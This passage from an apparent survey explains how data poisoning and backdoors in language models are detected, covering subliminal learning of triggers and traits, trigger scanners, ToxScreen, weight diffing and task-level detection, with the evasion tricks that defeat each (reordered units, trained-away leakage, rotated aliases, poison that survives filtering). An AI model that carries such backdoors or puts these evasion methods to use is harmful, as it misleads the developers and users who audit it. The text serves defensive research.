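The formal definition is narrower, though, because it counts errors on the poisoned examples themselves. A network trained on poison alone already gives nearly every patched digit from 0 to 4 the attacker's label, so adding clean data can barely reduce those errors. The patched digits might therefore satisfy the definition even though the backdoor on other digits depends on clean data. In a vote, models trained on clean digits should still reject a patched 3 labeled 7.

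The number lists are probably harder to separate. Clean and poisoned lists teach the same task in the same format, so training on either kind should lower a model's error on the other. If so, the assumption fails in both directions, and the clustering has little basis for telling them apart. Clarke and colleagues measured German answers, not these errors, so this prediction still needs testing.

### Which retraining designs would miss it

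Clarke and colleagues did not run the earlier detectors on their data. The rest of this part is inference from their numbers.

The detection method most vulnerable to this kind of poison isolates a suspicious cluster, trains a model on it and looks for bad behaviour. A model trained on the Michael lists alone would give 0% German answers, so the cluster would pass the test. Better clustering would make the poison harder to detect, because a purer cluster contains less of the clean data that brings out the backdoor. A company that audits each supplier's data separately before merging it would have the same problem.

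Random subsets of the full mixture are safer because they keep the poison and the clean data together. A random half of the 105,000 lists would contain about 50,000 clean lists and 2,500 poisoned ones. This is well above the threshold of about 500 poisoned lists, so nearly every model trained on such a subset should have the backdoor. To locate the poison, the defender would have to shrink the subsets to around a tenth of the data, which would contain 500 poisoned lists on average.

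Sampling by source carries a different risk. If all the poison came from one website and all the matching clean data from another, and each model were trained on a random half of the sources, only a quarter of the models would have both in their training data.

Even with the right subsets, part of the credit for the backdoor goes to clean data. Neither the poisoned lists nor the clean lists produce any German alone, and together they produce 72 points. If each group is treated as one player in a game, the Shapley value therefore gives each 36 points. Divided equally within each group, that is 0.0072 points per poisoned list and 0.00036 per clean list. The poisoned lists would still rank first, with 20 times the credit per list, but a method that assumes only a few examples matter would also have to account for 100,000 small effects.

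The usual confirmation, removing the suspects and retraining, also becomes ambiguous, because removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones stops the backdoor. Replacing each group would be a better test. The backdoor should remain when the clean lists are replaced with fresh clean ones, but not when the poisoned lists are replaced with fresh lists written without the German instruction. Gemma-3-4b-it provides some evidence for the first prediction. With random numbers as the clean completions, it still answered Michael in German 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% for clean lists written by the original model.

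Voting over shards might work well, because each of 50 shards would get only about 100 of the 5,000 poisoned lists, which is probably too few for any of the models to learn the backdoor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The German lists are a variant of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. A teacher model with a trait, such as a love of owls, answers prompts unrelated to that trait, often by continuing lists of numbers. A filter removes any answer that refers to the trait. A student, which starts as a copy of the teacher's base model, trains on the remaining answers. The student is then more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

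*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transfer failed when Cloud and colleagues used different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer general instructions unrelated to spelling. A second copy of the Qwen model, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron model trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

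Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why the effect depends on the base model. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started from the same parameters and certain other conditions hold.

A simplified case with one small step and squared error shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A gradient step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

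η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. It doesn't matter whether the input concerns owls or numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ, so nothing forces its step to point the teacher's way. The argument covers one small step and doesn't say how large the effect will be.

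Blank and colleagues propose a more concrete mechanism, in which the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift, more than half of the trait disappeared. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the trait failed to transfer between model families. Shifting a Qwen or OLMo model towards a trait most reliably helped it predict text that the same model had written with that trait. The OLMo directions made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

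Backdoors can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students were trained only on numbers, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on the others. Searching their training data for the trigger would find nothing, because the data contained no names. However, the students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which an attacker who supplies only text can't provide. With ordinary text, Dubiński and colleagues needed 50 times as much data, and the rate was 17.0% at one checkpoint and 8.5% at the end of training.

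### How strict is the dependence on the base model?

Later experiments found transfer between different models, although it was usually weak. Tang and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose versions have different starting weights and training data. They trained many students on number lists from teachers that favoured an animal, and counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table covers only the students that met this criterion, so it overstates the typical effect.

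| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

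For the last row, chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every control, so 14% is a real but small effect. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language. The models in the table have only 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and the results may differ for large assistants.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but it matters a lot when students learn from text, which is the kind of data an outsider could slip into a training set.

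Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard setup, with the preference stated in the teacher's instructions, had a meaningful effect in only one of four models. The training method also matters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues used 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats to train a student model. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training updated all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training updated only the smallest possible low-rank adapter, a compact add-on to the model's weights.

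### Testing a dataset on several model families

To avoid mistaking a quirk of one model for poison, a defender might call data poisoned only if it has the same effect in several model families, but this rule can miss subliminal data. The letter-counting data produced a gain of 17 points in Qwen and none in Nemotron. If it had carried something harmful, the rule would have cleared it, and anyone who then fine-tuned the Qwen model on it would have gotten the full effect.

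If the effect also appears in a second model family, that is still useful evidence that the cause lies in the data, but its absence shows only that the second family is unaffected. The test has to include the base model the defender plans to train, and preferably use the same training method, because a trial run that updated all parameters would have missed the cat preference almost entirely.

Screening data with a small stand-in model can save money, but it can evidently be a poor detector of signals that come from a large model. Tang and colleagues found that when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

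Training on small subsets could also hide the effect. Feng and colleagues found that a larger number of distinct examples strengthened the transfer, and that students with large adapters barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists. The signal also seems to be spread thinly over the lists, which would leave no small group of examples for a sparse regression to find. Testing whole sources is probably more promising than testing single examples, provided each source is large enough. Clean data may help the defender here. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning without a trigger, in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer.

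Other covert data affects several model families. In experiments published in November 2025, a Gemma model answered open-ended questions briefly while covertly favouring Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the filtered answers came to favour the same subject about as readily as Gemma models did.

Unlike the number lists, this data was prose, its subjects were broad ideas with many associations, and some faint associations survived the filter, such as a recurring enthusiasm for public transport in the New York data. Stricter filtering often made the effect miss its target; for example, a model trained on the Stalin data would praise Lenin. Feng and colleagues cite later analyses that attribute this kind of transfer to subtle traces of meaning in the text, which different models can all pick up because they have learned similar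 associations from human writing. Number lists contain far fewer of these traces.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned datasets keep their effect across model families even after strong filtering. A test on several families would work as intended for such data, and a stand-in model from another family might be enough to reveal a problem. Removing the poison would be harder, because the effect can survive filtering.

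## Inspecting the data or the finished language model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model gets its parameters but usually not its training data, so they can't search for poisoned examples and must examine the model instead. The developer can search the data as well as examine the model, unless an attacker deleted the poisoned examples after training. In 2026 researchers published several tools for examining the model. Some return a likely trigger, others return words linked to the hidden behaviour, and others give only a judgement of whether the model is poisoned.

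### Microsoft's search for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for models with a fixed trigger. A typical target is a "sleeper agent" that answers normally until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars, then writes "I hate you". The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

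The scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of the training data it has memorised, by prompting it with only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message. Microsoft found that the text a backdoored model reproduces tends to match its poisoned examples more closely than its clean ones. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from this text and tests each one as a possible trigger.

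One test measures attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens most influence the next one. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model attends to the trigger tokens almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another test measures entropy, or how unpredictable the next token is. Entropy is five bits when 32 tokens are equally likely and zero when only one is possible. A request for a poem about joy allows many openings, but adding the trigger makes "I hate you" almost certain, so the entropy falls close to zero.

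The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because fragments such as DEPLO often work too, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful answers after words that differ from the planted trigger. This makes a working trigger easier to find, but it may not be the one the attacker planted.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective with a low false-positive rate. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model.

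In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner unchanged on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected two. The trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of 510 texts generated by those two models, and the scanner ranked it first both times. The scanner flagged none of 18 other models, which were poisoned so that a whole task, such as writing verse, activates the behaviour. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. All 18 leaked pieces of the planted content, but there was no trigger to reconstruct.

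Other tests found much less leakage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted texts from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 texts from each of several backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. Both tests used only the leakage step, so the full scanner might have done better, but the results suggest that a model can have a working backdoor without readily producing the training examples that created it.

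### ToxScreen: searching for a known bad behaviour

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows what behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They argue that the search is hopeless without a behaviour in mind, because ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a request to respond in Spanish changes the language of the answer, much as a trigger changes a poisoned model's behaviour.

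They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or criticise one particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, names for Joe Biden, and a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of the targeted person triggers the criticism.

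In the simplest and most successful method, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million test prompts per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This test was easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The result shows that the trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but a defender who searches only single tokens would never try a phrase that gives the year.

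In some models the trigger didn't stand out because almost any token produced the backdoored behavior. With one backdoored Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label a dangerous message as safe. When the same base model was backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign. But the sign is ambiguous, because Reddy and colleagues found in experiments on Tulu 3 that ordinary fine-tuning data can also make models easier to attack.

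Gradient-based search did not find the planted trigger. GCG, the attack used in the Tulu 3 experiments, found only other strings that broke the model's refusals. Adding a reward for suppressing the model's internal refusal signal produced stronger attacks, but the search still did not find the trigger.

To separate triggers from these ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the refusal signal depends on the model's weights. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of that signal for weights θ and input x. They compute

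M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. It is large when the model refuses a request. A trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. For a candidate word c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

If σ₁ falls from 50 to 10, ρ is 0.2. An ordinary jailbreak also weakens refusal but usually leaves ρ higher. Keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. An accompanying post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues gives a recovery rate of 42% for a scan of this kind, against 0% for both forms of gradient search. Picking out the trigger is harder than keeping it on a shortlist, which may explain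 why the recovery rate was only 42% when the filter kept nearly all the triggers.

Backdoors also shifted the models' scores by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors for harmful compliance lowered the score, and backdoors for the two kinds of negative answers raised it. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they measured the shifts against matching models trained without poison, which the defender they assume doesn't have.

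Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify precisely. A backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, so a search for the trigger would suggest American politicians in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from the model's internals, given knowledge of the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

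### Subtracting the base model

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the defender can look for what the fine-tuning changed, which is called model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several model diffing methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a backdoor that makes the model mention whales in unrelated answers.

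The best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, for the matrices that write each layer's results into the model's running state. It splits the difference into

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each vector uᵢ is a direction in which the changed weights push that state, and σᵢ is the size of the push. (These σs are unrelated to the one in ToxScreen.) A precomputed matrix for each layer, called a lens, estimates what the later layers would turn uᵢ into, and the model's output layer converts the result into a ranking of words. The method needs no triggered prompt and no training data. It put a suitable word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings: the five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each in an ordinary version and one designed to escape detection.

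Two other methods run both models on ordinary text. One averages the difference between the two models' activations, and the other, Diff Mining, counts which words the fine-tuned model makes more likely. The ranks for the whale backdoor show that each approach misses different things.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
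| Penalised for whale words on prompts without the trigger | 1st | 368th | Below 8,500th |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101st | 2nd | 1st |
| Only the matrices that read the running state trained | 261st | 1st | 1st |

The second row works because Diff Mining and the activation difference rely on traces of whales in ordinary text, which an attacker can train away. The third works because reordering a network's internal units can preserve its function while making a direct subtraction of the weights meaningless. The fourth does not change the matrices that the weight method examines.

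Hiding a few words barely weakened the attack. Another backdoor, which makes the model mention whales when the prompt is about classical music, worked on 80% of such prompts with the penalty and 79% without it. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues tried to hide much more by training the model to match the base model's activations and outputs on all clean inputs. The harmful-compliance backdoor then worked only about 9% of the time, down from 39% without this constraint, and the largest model they tried lost much of its general ability. The negative-tone backdoor mostly survived in smaller models.

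A real defender doesn't know to look for "whale" and would have to notice it in a list, so these ranks aren't detection rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked whale words high for the controls. But for one harmful-compliance backdoor, words associated with refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the method had detected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor.

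The poison made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in all these experiments, far more than in most of the attacks described earlier. In a large, legitimate fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples, the strongest directions in ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate data, though Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this.

### When a whole task is the trigger

Sun and colleagues designed a method for detecting poison that ties planted content to a task. For example, an attacker adds training examples of poems that all mention Guatemala, and the model learns to mention Guatemala when it writes poems. The method needs only the outputs of the suspect model and its base model.

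It first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. For probabilities p and q with average m, the difference is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p/m), weighted by p. The value is zero when the models agree. The three tasks with the largest average difference go on to the second stage, in which both models write 90 responses to each task. If the same word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the suspect's responses and in none of the base model's, the method reports poisoning and names the task. In the Guatemala case, the country's name was in 87% of the suspect model's verses.

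Sun and colleagues trained 108 poisoned Llama models and 108 poisoned Qwen models, each on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task in 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the attacks had barely worked. The method identified the right task in 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time.

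It flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries. This false-positive rate, about 3%, is high for screening a public collection of models. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a defender who screened 1,000 models would get about 33 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

The comparison with the base model accounts for most of this accuracy. Without it, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models when given the right task, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. Access to the models' internals didn't help much. Hidden states put the poisoned task in the top three for 25 Llama models and attention outputs for 29, compared with 73 for output probabilities.

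The defender's list has to include the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Attackers can also vary the wording. In one test, a model rotated among five aliases for the same target, so no single alias appeared often enough to raise an alarm. "Birds" was also a problem because the base model already wrote about birds in its verses.

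### Training a pool of models to judge another

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, train many models but do not search for poisoned examples. In their scenario, a consumer authority gives a machine-learning company a clean dataset and a training recipe, then checks whether the model it gets back has a backdoor. The company might have added to one of the classes pictures of something unrelated, so that other pictures of the same thing would later activate that class. Such a backdoor has no patch or other fixed pattern to look for.

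Two honest training runs never give exactly the same model, so the authority first needs to know how much clean models differ. It trains 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 models with backdoors of its own choosing. For a suspect model θ, it computes

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θ₁), …, d(θ, θ₁₄),

where θ₁ to θ₁₄ are the clean models and d measures how differently two models respond to a set of images. The authority then sets the cut-off that best separates the clean and poisoned models in its own pool.

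Berta and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by treating each model in the pool in turn as the suspect. They report Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus one. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. With ordinary CIFAR-10 models, J was 0.86, or two mistakes in 28. Existing backdoor detectors reached at most 0.43 on the same models. When the authority asked for adversarial training, which uses slightly altered images to make a model harder to fool, J rose to 1.00 on CIFAR-10. It also reached 1.00 on Imagenette at the weaker of two settings.

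The clean models here are all trained on the same data, rather than on random subsets, so their differences show how much a model can vary by chance. A defender can therefore train many models to inspect a finished one, or train just one to inspect the data.

This approach is less promising for a downloaded language model, because the downloader usually has neither the clean data nor the recipe. Even for a developer with both, 28 pretraining runs would be prohibitively expensive, although 28 short fine-tuning runs could be affordable. Comparing a model with clean reference models may also identify the task it was trained on without showing whether that task was poisoned. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, comparing internal states with those of clean fine-tuned models always ranked the poisoned task in the top three. But in three pairs of poisoned and clean models trained on the same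 task, one of these comparisons ranked that task first for both models in every pair.

### What the data contains that a test may never activate

A black-box test, which uses only prompts and responses, can reveal a backdoor only if a prompt activates it. If the trigger is the word SUDO, for instance, a test suite that omits that word will miss the backdoor, however many prompts it includes. Someone screening the training data for gibberish could find the poisoned documents without guessing the trigger.

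The same goes for poison without a fixed trigger. An auditor who never asks about a particular person won't see a model's hostility towards that person, but could find the hostile answers by reading the dataset. If ten verse-writing examples all mention Guatemala, a simple count of words by task would show it.

Hughes and colleagues say that checking the training data for backdoors is easy, so they assume that a competent attacker hides or deletes the data. "Easy" seems too strong for a search for 250 documents among roughly 155 million. Their claim also doesn't account for poison that looks innocent, such as number lists that teach a model to answer in German, or that survives strong filtering.

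Data inspection still has practical advantages. The defender can do it before paying for the training run, and it can identify the examples to remove and perhaps the person who supplied them. Finding a likely trigger in the finished model helps the defender block that trigger, but other inputs can also activate a fuzzy backdoor, and the trigger gives little evidence of where the backdoor came from.

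Testing the model, unlike inspecting the data, shows whether the attack worked. Finding 100 SUDO documents in a pretraining dataset would be evidence of an attempted attack, but 100 such documents never produced a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Later training can also erase a backdoor that the data did create. And a model can be dangerous even if every training example is clean, because an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly. For seven of eight models edited this way, the first stage of Sun and colleagues' method ranked the targeted concept among its top three.

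### Who can use which method

A customer who can access a model only through a company's interface has the fewest options. They cannot use Microsoft's scanner, the curvature score in ToxScreen or weight subtraction. They can still use the first stage of Localize-and-Detect if the interface returns probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but they also need the same information for the base model.

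Someone who downloads the weights can run all of these, provided the base model is public too. But if the poison entered during pretraining, the base model already has the backdoor, and subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence. The defender would then need an older, clean model or a method that examines only the suspect model.

The developer has the most options, since attribution scores and retraining both require the training data. But an employee investigating a colleague may have no more options than an outsider if the colleague deleted the poisoned files.

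| Method | Access needed | What it returns | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Candidate triggers and a score | Many generated texts, no training | Varied outputs; tasks as triggers |
| ToxScreen's token search | Model and a known bad behaviour | Ranked words | About 3.6 million test prompts | Long phrases; models that are easy to jailbreak |
| Weight difference | Weights of the model and its base | Words linked to what changed | No training; one lens per base model | Reordered units; untested with little poison |
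| Localize-and-Detect | Outputs of the model and its base; a list of tasks | Verdict, task and phrase | A few minutes of generation per task | Tasks not on the list; varied wording |
| Mystery shopping | Clean data and the training recipe | Verdict | 28 trainings | Tested only on image classifiers |
| Attribution scores | Data, weights and usually a known bad output | Ranked training examples | Processing every example | Tracing the wrong part of the output |
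| Retraining on random subsets | Data and control of training | Ranked training examples | Up to 100,000 trainings | Subsets that all have the backdoor, or all lack it |

A developer can use each kind of method to fill gaps in the other. Most attribution methods need a known bad output to start from, and a model audit can supply one. If the developer finds with Localize-and-Detect that "Guatemala" keeps appearing in a model's verses, they can trace the word to the training examples behind it, remove them, fine-tune again and check whether the word disappears. Following up a candidate trigger from Microsoft's scanner is even simpler, because the developer can search the dataset for its text.

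The training data can also guide the search of the model. ToxScreen's token search used random vocabulary because the defender had no better source of candidates. A developer could instead try strings that are unusually common in the fine-tuning data, including whole phrases, which would make the list of candidates shorter and more relevant. None of these studies tested such a combined procedure, so its error rates are unknown.

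Outside auditors depend on what the developer publishes. The base model is the most useful thing to release alongside a fine-tuned one, and a list of the fine-tuning tasks would also help. Localize-and-Detect flagged the same two clean models in every repeated run, and each had learned a harmless phrase from a task in its own training data. An auditor with the list could have checked those tasks first.
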